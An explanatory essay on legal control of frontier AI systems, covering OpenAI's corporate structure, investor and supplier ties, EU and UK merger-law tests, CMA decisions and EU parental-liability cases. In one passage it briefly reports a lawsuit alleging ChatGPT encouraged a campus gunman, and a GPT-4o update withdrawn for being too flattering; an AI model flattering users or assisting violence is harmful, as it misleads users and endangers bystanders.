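# Who controls a frontier AI system? Legal definitions of control and responsibility for training and deployment

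## What is there to control in a frontier AI system, and who holds it?

A frontier AI system is a product or service built on one of the most capable AI models of its time, such as OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. Making one requires a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips work for weeks or months to fit a model to enormous amounts of data. The chips, money, staff and customers are usually spread across several companies. It is therefore often unclear who controls a system, both when it does harm and when a government wants to know in advance who would be responsible for any harm. Competition authorities, foreign-investment reviewers, accountants and courts all have definitions of control, but they drew up most of them with other industries in mind. "Control" here means legal power held by people and companies, not the technical restraint of a model.

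### The decisions

Power over a frontier system is power over a number of separate decisions, and a company can hold one of them without the rest.

1. Starting a training run and paying for it. A run at the frontier ties up a large computing cluster, so somebody must commit chips and money before anyone knows how the model will turn out.
2. Choosing the training data and the safety tests. The developer's staff settle what the model learns from, which dangerous abilities to look for, and what result would be bad enough to stop for.
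3. Holding the weights. These are the numbers, hundreds of billions of them or more in a large model, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to an input. They sit in computer files. Whoever has a copy and enough compute (computing capacity) can run the model, alter it or strip out its safeguards, with or without a legal right to do so.
4. Releasing the model, whether to the public, to chosen customers or only to the company's own staff. A developer can also publish the weights, and cannot take them back afterwards.
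5. Modifying it after release, through further training, new standing instructions or different filters.
6. Monitoring what people do with it, and acting on what one sees.
7. Switching it off. This is easy for a company that runs the model on machines it commands. For a developer whose weights are already on strangers' computers it is impossible.

Training covers decisions about the training run, the data and the tests, and deployment covers release and everything after it. Custody of the weights matters to both.

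OpenAI's own statements suggest that a developer keeps making decisions about a model after its release, which is easy to overlook. *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) quotes several of these statements. In it, Madison Askins, a bystander whom a gunman wounded at Florida State University in April 2025, alleges that ChatGPT assisted and encouraged the attacker. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering, and went back to an earlier version. The company also says it sends the conversations of users who seem to be planning violence to a small team of reviewers, who can ban an account and may refer an imminent threat to the police. Whatever the outcome of the lawsuit, someone at OpenAI made these decisions, or had the means to make them, long after training ended.

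### Companies as separate persons

Companies make most of these decisions, and courts treat each company as a separate person that can own property, sign contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. This status is called legal personality. A company's debts are therefore its own, and under the rule of limited liability its shareholders can lose no more than they invested. A parent is an organisation that controls another company, its subsidiary, usually through a majority of the votes. Limited liability protects a parent just as it protects someone with ten shares.

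Microsoft's investment in OpenAI illustrates the rule. Microsoft, one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, reported in its annual filing for the year to 30 June 2026 that it had committed to invest $13.0 billion in the company and had paid $11.9 billion of that. If a court ordered OpenAI to pay damages far beyond its means, Microsoft could lose its investment, might have to pay the remaining $1.1 billion, and would probably struggle to collect the $6.0 billion that OpenAI owed it on 30 June under their commercial agreements. But the injured parties could not make Microsoft pay the rest of the damages just because it held shares.

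They might have another ground, because limited liability protects a shareholder only as a shareholder, not for its own conduct. If Microsoft sells a product with an OpenAI model inside and the product hurts someone, the claim against Microsoft concerns what Microsoft did, not its stake in OpenAI. In exceptional cases, a court or regulator also holds a parent company responsible for its subsidiary's conduct. Much of the dispute about control is over how wide those exceptions should be for AI companies.

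"Responsibility" can mean accountability, which covers duties to test a model, report on it and answer a regulator's questions. It can also mean liability, which is having to pay compensation for harm or a penalty for breaking a rule. A developer that performs every test and files every report may still owe damages if its model injures somebody, and one that fails to file a report may owe a fine even if nobody was harmed. Accountability and liability also suit different parties. A shareholder who never sees the test results cannot usefully report on them. A subsidiary that runs a model but owns almost nothing can answer a regulator's questions but could not pay substantial damages.

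### OpenAI since October 2025

OpenAI shows how widely ownership, operation, financing and use can be separated. It started as a nonprofit in 2015, added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and announced a new arrangement on 28 October 2025. According to its web page *Our structure*, the nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation and the business is OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. Such a company must advance a stated mission and consider interests besides those of its shareholders.

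The Foundation is the Group's parent, even though it held only 26% of the shares when the deal closed. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation has special voting rights that no other shareholder has. It appoints every director of the Group and can replace them at any time. Its Safety and Security Committee also oversees safety practices across the whole organisation, including the Group.

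The strength of the Foundation's position is debatable. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had fought OpenAI's original restructuring plan, reads the final terms as giving the Foundation approval rights over safety and security decisions, with the power to halt a model's release. It also says that the Foundation has the sole right to appoint the Group's directors but not the sole right to dismiss them, which OpenAI's own account doesn't mention. If that is correct, someone else can remove a director the Foundation wants to keep, though only the Foundation can name the successor.

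The boards of the Foundation and the Group also overlap. OpenAI listed eight Foundation directors, including its chief executive, Sam Altman, and seven of them were to serve on the Group's board as well. The eighth, Zico Kolter, the chair of the safety committee, became a non-voting observer there. OpenAI undertook to move one more director off the Group's board within a year. It defends the overlap as a way to avoid fragmented governance, which may be a fair reason, but the overlap also means that most of the Foundation's directors would have to consider removing themselves when deciding whether to replace the Group's board.

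Microsoft's stake has since fallen to about 25%, according to its annual filing, and Microsoft does not count OpenAI as a subsidiary in its accounts. Its contracts with OpenAI may well matter more than its shares. Under the amended terms Microsoft (2026) announced in April, it has a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap. New OpenAI products go first to Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support them, but OpenAI may now serve its customers from any cloud.

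None of this gives Microsoft a vote on what OpenAI trains, but it does make the two companies depend heavily on each other. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter to 30 September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue. OpenAI plans to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services, according to *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (24matins, 2026). Microsoft could presumably use its position as a supplier to make a training run very difficult, and OpenAI is a large enough customer that it could hurt Microsoft too. Microsoft did not say in its announcement what would happen if the Foundation's committee halted a model that Microsoft was licensed to use.

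Several of the other big investors are also suppliers. In the spring of 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and the chip maker Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank $30 billion each, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). At that valuation, $50 billion buys a little under 6% of the company. The financing came with commitments on Nvidia's next generation of hardware and a much larger deal with Amazon's cloud business, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI raises $110 billion in largest-ever private tech funding round*. SoftBank and Oracle, a software and cloud company, are also OpenAI's partners in Stargate, a data centre programme for which the three had planned nearly 7 gigawatts of capacity by September 2025, TechInformed reported. Investment firms such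 as a16z, MGX and TPG, which helped lead the 2026 round according to Converge Digest, supply only money.

The conditions on an investment can matter as much as the amount. Of Amazon's $50 billion, $35 billion depends on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone. A term like that can influence OpenAI's directors even if Amazon has no board seat. OpenAI took a step towards a share offering in June, when it confidentially filed preliminary papers, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026).

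SoftBank expected to own about 13% of OpenAI, for a total investment of $64.6 billion, once it had paid all of its latest $30 billion (SoftBank, *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI*, 2026). It borrowed $10 billion to make the second $10 billion payment on 1 July (SoftBank, *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI*, 2026). The banks that lent SoftBank this money are helping to fund OpenAI, but they appear to have no say in what it does.

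The structure below the level of the Group is much less clear, and the most detailed account of it consists of allegations in Askins's lawsuit against six OpenAI entities and Altman personally. She alleges "upon information and belief" that one of the six, OpenAI Holdings, LLC, is a wholly owned subsidiary of the Group and the legal owner of the technology. American plaintiffs use that phrase for claims they believe are true but cannot vouch for at first hand. She attributes the building of ChatGPT to three different entities. She alleges that OpenAI Group builds and markets it, that OpenAI OpCo, LLC carried out the daily research, development and deployment, and that OAI International, formerly OpenAI, LLC, controlled product development, research and deployment. She describes a fourth entity, OpenAI Global, LLC, as the main vehicle for outside investors such as Microsoft. She also alleges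 that all the defendants together owned, trained, tested and distributed the product.

This probably reflects how the company looks from outside rather than loose drafting. Somebody who has been hurt can find out that ChatGPT comes from OpenAI, but it is harder to find out which of half a dozen legal entities employs the engineers, holds the weights or approved the release. Since a judgment against one entity does not bind the others, a careful lawyer sues them all.

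A hospital might offer its patients an advice service built on an OpenAI model that it rents through Azure. If Askins is right, OpenAI Holdings owns the model. Microsoft operates the machines the model runs on, SoftBank and its lenders have paid for some of OpenAI's work, and the hospital decides which patients use the service and for what. The Foundation appoints the board of the company that owns OpenAI Holdings, but does none of these things itself.

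### Entities and activities, powers held and powers used

In that example it is hard to say who "controls the system", partly because the phrase can refer to two kinds of power. Control of an entity is power over a company's decisions as a whole, through shares, board seats, contracts or dependence. Control of an activity is power over one operation, such as starting a training run or releasing a model, whoever owns the company that performs it. The Foundation controls OpenAI Group as an entity. The hospital controls no company but itself, but it has nearly complete control of one activity, the use of the model on its own patients. Microsoft also controls an activity when it decides whether to put an OpenAI model into its own products. Regulators have spent years on the separate question of whether Microsoft has enough influence to control OpenAI as an entity. The CMA, the UK's competition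 authority, opened its *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* in 2023 and decided in March 2025 that the partnership did not qualify for a merger investigation.

The power to halt a release bears on a single activity, but the Foundation has it only because it sits at the top of the entity. A definition based on control of entities covers the Foundation but not the hospital. One based on control of activities clearly covers the hospital, but it covers the Foundation only if control includes a veto that the Foundation may never have exercised.

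That last condition raises the other distinction, between having power and using it. The Foundation has the right to replace directors even if it never replaces one, and anyone with the documents can confirm this before any harm occurs. Proving that a parent used its power takes evidence of what its people said and did, and usually happens after the event. A rule that bases liability on having power will therefore be simpler to apply, but it will cover owners who never interfered. Requiring proof that the power was used would exempt them, but it would also exempt an owner who could have stopped a reckless release and deliberately avoided asking about it.

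Legal power does not always decide the outcome, even when its holder uses it. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, which had legal control of the business and still does, exercised its right to dismiss Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the staff then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had no seat on the board but had offered them jobs. Within five days of his dismissal, Altman was back and most of the directors who had voted against him had left the board.

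## How does merger law define control, and what did it find in AI partnerships?

Altman's return to OpenAI led the CMA to ask whether Microsoft had gained the power to run the company. Merger law lets an authority examine a deal that brings one business under the control of another, and prohibit it if necessary. Since an investor can gain control without buying a majority of the shares, the definition of control has to include contracts and dependence as well as votes. The EU and the UK define control differently, and the UK definition covers much weaker forms of influence.

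### Decisive influence in EU law

Article 3(2) of the 2004 EU Merger Regulation defines control as the possibility of exercising decisive influence on an undertaking, the EU's term for a business of any legal form. The influence may come from "rights, contracts or any other means", alone or in combination, and the assessment considers facts as well as legal entitlements. The *Commission Consolidated Jurisdictional Notice under Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2008) is the main guide to this definition. It explains how the European Commission, the EU's executive, applies the definition, but the EU's courts are free to disagree with the Commission's interpretation.

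Because the possibility of influence is enough, the Commission doesn't have to show that an investor has used it or ever will. But the possibility must be effective, as the EU's Court of First Instance held in *Cementbouw v Commission* in 2006, so a formal power that an investor couldn't use in practice should not count. If a company holds shares merely as a vehicle for someone else, the Commission treats the person who can direct the vehicle as having control. An investor can also acquire control without doing anything, for instance when another large shareholder leaves.

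A contract, such as a lease of an entire business, can give control if it provides power over the other company's management and resources similar to that gained by buying its shares or assets. The contract must also run for a very long time, ordinarily without letting the company that granted the rights end it early, because the Regulation covers only lasting changes of control. The Commission has accepted contracts of eight years and of ten to fifteen years, and has rejected a period of three years. A franchise agreement normally does not qualify, because the franchisee runs the business on its own account even if the franchisor owns essential parts of the assets. A technology licence qualifies only if it is exclusive in at least some territory and transfers a revenue-earning activity.

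Economic dependence can also give one company control over another, but the Commission treats this as exceptional. It can happen when very important long-term supply agreements, or credit from a supplier or customer, are combined with structural links between the two companies, such as a shareholding. In a 1992 case, CCIE/GTE, the Commission found no control because the commercial agreements were only temporary. An AI developer that cannot train a model without one supplier's chips is therefore under that supplier's legal control only if the dependence is likely to last and the two companies also have a structural link.

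Control may belong to one company or to several. Sole control usually comes from a majority of the votes, but a minority shareholder can have it through special rights, such as the right to appoint more than half of the board. The OpenAI Foundation seems to qualify, since it appoints all of OpenAI Group's directors. A minority shareholder can also have sole control in practice if so few others attend shareholders' meetings that it can expect a stable majority. The Commission also recognises "negative" sole control, where a single shareholder can block strategic decisions but cannot impose its own. A shareholder with 50% of the votes usually has negative sole control if several others share the remaining half.

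Joint control exists when two or more companies can each block another company's strategic decisions, so they have to agree on them. The clearest case is a joint venture whose two parents have equal votes. Parents may also have joint control without equal votes or formal vetoes if each contributes something the venture cannot do without. The Commission gives the example of a minority shareholder that alone has the necessary know-how and plays a major part in the operation, while the majority shareholder is merely a financial investor.

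### Which vetoes give control

A veto can amount to decisive influence, but only if it concerns the company's strategy. The Commission distinguishes these vetoes from protective rights, which minority investors normally get to guard against fundamental changes to the company.

| Veto over | How the Commission treats it |
|---|---|
| Appointing and dismissing senior management | Usually gives decisive influence |
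| The budget | Usually gives decisive influence |
| The business plan | May be enough alone if the plan sets out detailed aims and measures, but not if it contains only general declarations |
| Investments | Depends on the level: a veto over only extremely large investments is closer to ordinary investor protection |
| Technology or new product lines | Can be an important element where technology or innovation is central to the market |
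| Changes to the company's statutes or capital, its sale or its winding-up | Protects the investor and does not give control |

A single strategic veto may be enough to give an investor control, depending on its terms and on how important its subject is to the business. The investor does not need a say in the company's day-to-day running. If an investor has several vetoes, the Commission assesses them together.

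The Notice gives no example of a veto over product releases on safety grounds, such as the one Not For Private Gain attributes to the OpenAI Foundation. Such a veto closely resembles a veto over new product lines, and it could stop much of the business of a company that depends on releasing models. The argument against counting it towards control is that its purpose is not commercial. The Commission disregards powers that a state exercises as a public authority, provided that they only protect the public interest and are neither intended to give the state decisive influence over the business nor have that effect. But the Notice has no similar exemption for private foundations, and even for states the effect of the power matters as well as the motive. A safety veto with large commercial effects would therefore probably count towards control.

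### The British scale

UK merger law has three levels of control. Section 26 of the Enterprise Act 2002 distinguishes them, and the CMA explains them in guidance it revised in 2025.

The lowest level is material influence, which a company has if it can affect another company's policy without determining it. "Policy" means strategic conduct in the market, including commercial objectives, senior appointments, the budget, business plans and major investments. As in the EU, the ability is enough, even if the company never uses it. More than 25% of the votes in a UK company will usually give material influence, because the holder can then block the special resolutions that many important decisions require. A smaller stake generally gives material influence only in combination with other factors, and the CMA has only rarely found it below 15%. A single board seat is unlikely to be enough without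 a significant stake or another source of influence over the company. Protective rights, such as access to certain information or a right to exit, are unlikely to give material influence by themselves.

Contracts can create material influence more easily than they can create control under the EU test. A lender may have material influence if it could threaten to withdraw a loan unless the borrower follows a certain policy. The supplier of an important input that is hard to get elsewhere may also have it, as may a partner whose consent the company needs before it launches a product or works with somebody else. But dependence, exclusivity and close relations are not enough unless they give the other company some ability to influence strategic decisions, a condition the CMA takes from the Competition Appeal Tribunal's 2013 Eurotunnel judgment.

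De facto control is the ability to determine policy without a majority of the votes. A shareholder is likely to have it if it controls more than half of the votes actually cast at meetings. An investor with great expertise might also have it if the company follows its advice more than its shareholding seems to warrant. Legal control, the highest level, generally means more than 50% of the votes. Each move to a higher level can trigger its own review, so an investor that increases its control in stages may face three reviews. Greater influence within the same level does not trigger one.

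*Government proposes reset of the UK's competition regime* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Willkie, contrasts material influence with the higher threshold of decisive influence used in many other countries. But the British and European levels of control don't correspond exactly. Under EU law, a veto over the budget usually gives decisive influence. For the CMA, vetoes over strategy point to material influence, while de facto control requires the ability to determine policy, not merely obstruct it. An investor with strong vetoes and nothing else could therefore have control under EU law but only material influence under UK law.

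### What Microsoft had at OpenAI

The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) is the fullest public account of the partnership up to early 2025, although the CMA cut many passages from the published text at the companies' request. Microsoft had invested over $13 billion: $1 billion in July 2019, an undisclosed amount in March 2021, $10 billion in January 2023 and another undisclosed amount in October 2024. The total presumably includes money promised but not yet paid, since Microsoft's later annual filing gives a lower figure for actual payments.

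In return, Microsoft got a capped share of OpenAI's profits and very little formal say. Its voting rights were limited to those that normally protect a financial investor. A company wholly owned by the nonprofit set OpenAI's strategy and managed it day to day, and Microsoft could not appoint a director at any level. The 2019 and 2021 agreements had let it appoint one to the nonprofit's board, but it never did, and the 2023 agreements dropped the right. In December 2023, after Altman's return, Microsoft gained the right to send a non-voting observer, but that right ended in July 2024.

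Microsoft was also OpenAI's exclusive supplier of compute, for both research and products. It had to build a series of supercomputers, which OpenAI had to buy. In January 2025, as OpenAI's demand for compute grew, the two companies loosened this arrangement. Microsoft allowed OpenAI to build extra capacity with others, primarily for research and training, which made the Stargate project possible. Microsoft kept a right of first refusal over new capacity, so OpenAI could go to other suppliers only for what Microsoft did not provide. It also kept its exclusivity over the API, the interface through which outside developers use OpenAI's models. OpenAI also made a large new commitment to Azure.

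Microsoft had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, with some exclusions, including artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work). OpenAI kept the right to use its own technology, and each company paid the other a share of certain revenues. The terms had already shifted in OpenAI's favour. In 2019 only Microsoft could commercialise new technology from the partnership, but OpenAI gained some right to do so in 2021.

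OpenAI decided which models to develop and what research to pursue. Its main 2023 commercial agreement with Microsoft had a term of about eight years, as long as one of the contracts that the European Commission accepted as a basis for control in other industries. However, the agreement did not give Microsoft the power to manage OpenAI.

### Why the CMA found influence but not control

By the time the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman, the CMA could review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI only if Microsoft's influence had increased to de facto control. The CMA believed that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019, and Microsoft acknowledged this. But the CMA generally has only four months to act after a merger has taken place and become public, and it had not acted in that time. It saw no reason to investigate in 2019, because the AI sector was at a much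 earlier stage and OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK. In February 2023, Microsoft sent the CMA a briefing note about the new agreements. The CMA again decided not to investigate, because Microsoft's influence had probably existed since 2019 and the new terms had not changed it.

Altman's dismissal suggested that such a step might have occurred, and the CMA opened its inquiry three weeks later. The evidence did not show that it had. The board had acted for reasons unconnected with Microsoft and gave it less than an hour's notice of the announcement. Over the following days, Microsoft had hardly any direct contact with the board and dealt mainly with Altman and other executives. It temporarily hired Altman and offered jobs to OpenAI's staff, and the CMA accepted that he might not have been reinstated otherwise. But OpenAI's staff and executives had organised the petition for his return.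 Microsoft learned of the proposed new board indirectly, through Altman, and its views were not decisive. The CMA called it "an influential actor, rather than a driver". On this account, several parties together overcame the board, and Microsoft could not have done so alone.

Microsoft had more day-to-day influence over OpenAI than its formal rights suggest. It was in regular contact with OpenAI's senior managers and had used its position as the largest funder to exert considerable influence over commercial policy. A right that protects an investor may give it little influence until the company needs its agreement. OpenAI told the CMA that Microsoft had an incentive to use one of its rights, which the published text does not identify, to increase its influence during the planned restructuring. The CMA classed the right as a type of investor protection but thought the way Microsoft may have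 used it was consistent with a high degree of influence.

Microsoft could also put pressure on OpenAI through its supply of compute. The CMA found that Microsoft's conduct had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with certain companies that used other clouds. OpenAI at first denied that Microsoft had even material influence, but in September 2024 it sent the CMA a submission about Microsoft's position over five critical inputs, with examples of how Microsoft had used them as leverage. The two companies' internal documents also apparently contradicted their initial account of Microsoft's consent rights.

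Two possible deals from the first half of 2023 show how hard it can be to tell whether Microsoft influenced OpenAI's choices or simply agreed with them. In one, OpenAI talked to Microsoft about collaborating with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the published decision does not explain why. The company seems to have built its product anyway, using OpenAI's API. In the other, Apple approached OpenAI about putting ChatGPT features into its devices. Microsoft seems to have been content with that, and OpenAI and Apple later became partners.

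OpenAI had also acted against Microsoft's interests. In August 2023 it launched ChatGPT Enterprise, which Microsoft said directly targeted its existing business customers. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors including Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia, and obtained a $4.4 billion credit facility from a group of banks. Microsoft also invested in that round, but the new money made OpenAI less dependent on it. The nonprofit's board had grown from four members to ten, most of them independent.

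The CMA concluded that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" but that it could not determine OpenAI's commercial policy. Microsoft could make some choices slow or expensive for OpenAI and may have been able to rule out a few, but it could not decide what OpenAI would do instead.

This conclusion is reasonable but less secure than it sounds. The test is whether one company is able to determine another's policy, and a company with that ability might still leave it unused most of the time. Examples of OpenAI acting independently are therefore weak evidence that Microsoft lacks this ability, unless Microsoft would have wanted to stop it. The new compute terms are one of the better examples because they let OpenAI give other providers business that had previously gone only to Microsoft. But OpenAI got its extra capacity through waivers from Microsoft, so it had still needed Microsoft's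 permission.

The timing of those terms mattered because the CMA had to judge the partnership in its current form. It gave particular weight to recent changes, announced by Microsoft on 21 January 2025, that had reduced OpenAI's reliance on Microsoft for compute. According to its timetable, the CMA formally launched the merger inquiry on 4 March, after fifteen months of preliminary work, and announced its decision the next day. It did not say whether Microsoft had de facto control under the old terms. Since it said that there is no "bright line" between material influence and de facto control, the case may well have been close before January.

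The CMA linked the renegotiation to OpenAI's demand for compute and did not suggest that the companies had wanted to avoid a review. Still, companies under investigation can affect the outcome by rewriting their contract before the authority decides.

Later changes in ownership have not obviously reopened the matter. OpenAI's restructuring gave Microsoft a large stake, where previously it had almost no votes. But Microsoft already had material influence, so the CMA would again have to find de facto control before it could act.

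### Mistral, Anthropic and the authorities outside Britain

The CMA looked at three similar partnerships in 2024 and, for varying reasons, did not take any of them to a full merger investigation.

Microsoft invested far less in Mistral, a French AI developer, than in OpenAI. Mobile World Live's *UK watchdog drops Microsoft, Mistral partnership probe* puts the Mistral investment at $16 million and reports that Mistral could also use Microsoft's supercomputing infrastructure and offer its models on Azure. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with Mistral AI* (2024) found that Microsoft had not acquired even material influence over Mistral, and Fortune (2024) reported that the CMA closed the case on that ground.

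In the Mistral case, the CMA set out how it would approach such partnerships. It considers whether agreements on compute, distribution and future collaboration make the developer so dependent on its partner that the partner can influence or control its commercial policy. MLex's *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers* objects that this test is vague, and broad enough to cast suspicion on almost any large technology company's investment in an AI developer, which might discourage such investment. The objection has some merit, because every developer depends on its suppliers to some extent and the CMA has not said how much dependence is too much. But Mistral used Microsoft's infrastructure and sales platform and the CMA still decided not to investigate, so it evidently does not treat every such deal as a source of influence.

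Amazon's partnership with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, fell outside review because of its size. Amazon had a non-exclusive licence to Anthropic's models and a right to advise Anthropic on significant business issues. According to the CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision*, it was also entitled to early notice of any potential change of control so that it could make a counteroffer. The CMA thought consultation and advice rights could in principle contribute to material influence, as the blog Competition Intelligence (2024) reports, but it did not need to decide whether they did here.

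The CMA can review a merger only if it meets a test of size as well as one of control. In 2024, the target's UK turnover had to exceed £70 million, or the companies together had to account for at least 25% of the supply of some kind of goods or services in the UK. Silicon Republic's *UK competition watchdog closes Amazon-Anthropic probe* reported that Amazon and Anthropic met neither condition. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) therefore leaves open whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. The turnover threshold is now £100 million, but Anthropic has grown so much that its UK turnover might well exceed that if a similar deal were made today.

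The CMA also ended its inquiry into Google, Anthropic's other large backer, without a full investigation (*Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry*, 2024), apparently because it did not find that Google had material influence. The CMA did establish jurisdiction over Microsoft's hiring of the core team of Inflection, another AI developer, because it regarded the team, its know-how and the accompanying licences as a business that Microsoft had acquired.

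Fortune reported in May 2024 that European Commission officials saw no need for a formal investigation of Microsoft and OpenAI because the partnership didn't meet the definition of a takeover. The Commission's Notice would suggest the same result, since Microsoft had no say in senior appointments and its votes were mostly protective. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, had dropped the matter in November 2023 for a reason closer to the British one. German law also covers some influence below the level of control, and the authority thought Microsoft had probably acquired such influence in 2019. But OpenAI did too little business in Germany at that time for the deal to be reviewable.

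### Changes to the British test since 2025

In 2025, the CMA consulted on guidance to clarify how it applies the material-influence test, without changing the law. The resulting guidance, which draws on the AI cases, lists agreements to supply compute or confer intellectual property rights as potential sources of material influence. It cites OpenAI as a company over which Microsoft had a high degree of influence without voting rights.

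Ministers wanted to go further. In the UK government's *Refining Our Competition Regime* (2026), a consultation from January, they proposed a closed list of factors that the CMA could consider for both material influence and de facto control:

- a shareholding or share of the votes above some threshold (15% is the example), or a smaller one in combination with other factors
- seats on the board or rights to appoint directors
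- special votes or vetoes over strategic decisions
- access to confidential strategic information
- commercial, financial or consultancy arrangements

The list would probably not have changed the OpenAI case, because Microsoft's funding, compute contracts and licence all fit easily under commercial and financial arrangements. MLex's objection would also remain, because a company would know which facts the CMA may look at but not how much dependence amounts to influence.

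Giles and Daniels (2026) report in *Pushing ahead* that the government confirmed in the King's Speech of 13 May 2026 that it would go ahead with a Competition Reform Bill. At the end of October, however, the UK government's consultation page, *Refining our competition regime*, still said that officials were analysing the responses. The three levels in the 2002 Act therefore appear unchanged, and the CMA can still consider factors outside the proposed list.

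### Commercial policy and safety

Merger control exists to protect competition. EU law covers only lasting changes of control because it is meant to address lasting changes in market structure. The CMA investigated Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI because it was also concerned about competition. It feared that Microsoft might restrict access to OpenAI's models for rival cloud companies and office software makers. It also thought the partnership could affect the market for specialised AI compute, in which OpenAI was potentially an important customer.

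None of this required the CMA to find out who chose OpenAI's safety tests or who could delay a release. In its early submissions, OpenAI emphasised that it alone decided which models to develop and how to divide its resources between research and training, safety work, and commercial products. It offered this as evidence of its independence from Microsoft, and the CMA made no finding about the claim on safety work.

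The CMA's decision that Microsoft lacked de facto control of OpenAI is therefore poor evidence that Microsoft had no say over safety. The CMA could have reached the same decision whether or not Microsoft had a contractual right to delay a risky model, as long as Microsoft could not determine OpenAI's commercial policy.

A merger authority also asks whether control has changed, so it need not examine an owner that has been in control all along. The CMA's decision mentioned the nonprofit's power over OpenAI as background and did not depend on whether the nonprofit had used that power well. The CMA also said its decision did not mean that the partnership raised no competition concerns.

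The European Commission warns in its Notice that "control" may have a different meaning in other areas of law, such as banking supervision, tax and the media. Competition law also uses the term "decisive influence" outside merger review, to help determine when a parent company must pay a fine for what its subsidiary did.

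## When does decisive influence make an owner liable?

Under Article 3(2) of the Merger Regulation, an investor controls a company if it could exercise decisive influence, whether or not it ever does. A fine punishes past conduct, so the Commission must establish that a parent actually exercised decisive influence before fining it for its subsidiary's conduct. The two tests are closer in practice, because the EU's courts presume that a parent exercised decisive influence over a subsidiary it wholly owns, and parents have hardly ever proved otherwise.

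### From the subsidiary's offence to the parent's fine

The EU's rules against cartels and abuses of market power apply to undertakings rather than to individual companies, so the Commission can fine a parent company. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, set out the reasoning in four steps in *Akzo Nobel v Commission* (2009, available on BAILII).

1. An undertaking is an economic unit. It may consist of several persons, companies or human beings, who are separate in law.
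2. A subsidiary and its parent form a single economic unit if the subsidiary does not decide its own conduct on the market but follows the parent's instructions in all material respects. Judges look at the economic, organisational and legal links between them.
3. If part of the unit breaks the competition rules, the unit is responsible. But only a person in law can receive a decision or pay a fine, so the Commission must name one or more persons within the unit.
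4. A parent and subsidiary that the Commission fines together are jointly and severally liable, which means that it can collect the whole amount from either. National courts settle how they share the cost.

At no step does the Commission have to show that the parent ordered the offence or knew about it.

The Commission fined the top company of Akzo Nobel, a Dutch chemicals group, and four subsidiaries €20.99 million jointly over a cartel in choline chloride, a vitamin used in animal feed. The group contested the fine. The top company owned all of the subsidiaries' shares, and the Court held that a parent with full ownership can exercise decisive influence over a subsidiary and is presumed to do so. The Commission needs to prove only the shareholding. To rebut this presumption, the parent must produce enough evidence that the subsidiary acts independently on the market.

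Akzo Nobel argued that the Commission needed evidence of influence beyond share ownership, and that only influence over commercial policy in the strict sense, such as prices and distribution, should count. The Court rejected both arguments. A parent that lets local managers set prices may therefore still fail to rebut the presumption, because judges will also consider matters such as who appoints those managers and whom they report to.

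Belonging to the unit can also raise the maximum fine. Competition fines may not exceed 10% of turnover, and the Court of First Instance (2007), which heard Akzo Nobel's case before the appeal, held that this limit applies to the combined turnover of the whole unit.

If a parent owns much less than the whole subsidiary, the Commission ordinarily has to prove both that the parent could exercise decisive influence and that it did, as Kalintiri (2018) explains in *Revisiting Parental Liability in EU Competition Law*. The Commission proved both against Toshiba, which held only 35.5% of a joint venture but had vetoes that went beyond a minority shareholder's normal protection. In merger cases, the Commission distinguishes strategic vetoes from protective rights in much the same way.

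### An investment bank and a truck dealer

An investor can trigger the presumption through votes instead of shares, as the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *The Goldman Sachs Group v Commission* (2021). From July 2005, Goldman Sachs owned Prysmian, an Italian maker of power cables, through its private equity funds. The funds held all of Prysmian's shares for just 41 days, then about 91%, and then about 84% until Prysmian's flotation in May 2007. Goldman's own interest in the funds was only about a third, but throughout this period it controlled all the votes attached to Prysmian's shares. The Court reasoned that the presumption is based on the control that comes with full ownership, so an investor with all the votes is in the same position as one with all the shares.

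After the flotation, Goldman no longer had all the votes, and its holding fell to as little as about 26%, according to the law firm Macfarlanes. The Commission therefore had to rely on other evidence. Goldman could appoint directors, call shareholders' meetings and propose that directors be dismissed. Its managers sat on Prysmian's boards and strategic committee, and Prysmian sent it monthly reports. The EU's courts accepted that this evidence together proved actual influence. Some of it concerned rights Goldman held rather than occasions when it used them, so evidence that an owner could exercise influence can help prove that it did.

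Prysmian was fined about €105 million for taking part in a cartel, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Parental liability of investment funds for cartel practices* (2021). Goldman Sachs was jointly liable for €37.3 million of the fine, even though it had invested on behalf of others.

A subsidiary can also be liable for its parent's infringement. Between 1997 and 1999 a Spanish company, Sumal, bought two trucks from Mercedes Benz Trucks España, a subsidiary of the German manufacturer Daimler. In 2016 the Commission found that Daimler had taken part in a cartel. Sumal sued the subsidiary for compensation, although the Commission's decision had not named it. The Court of Justice allowed such claims in 2021, provided the claimant proves that the two companies formed an economic unit at the time of the infringement, according to its press release *The victim of an infringement of EU competition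 law* (2021).

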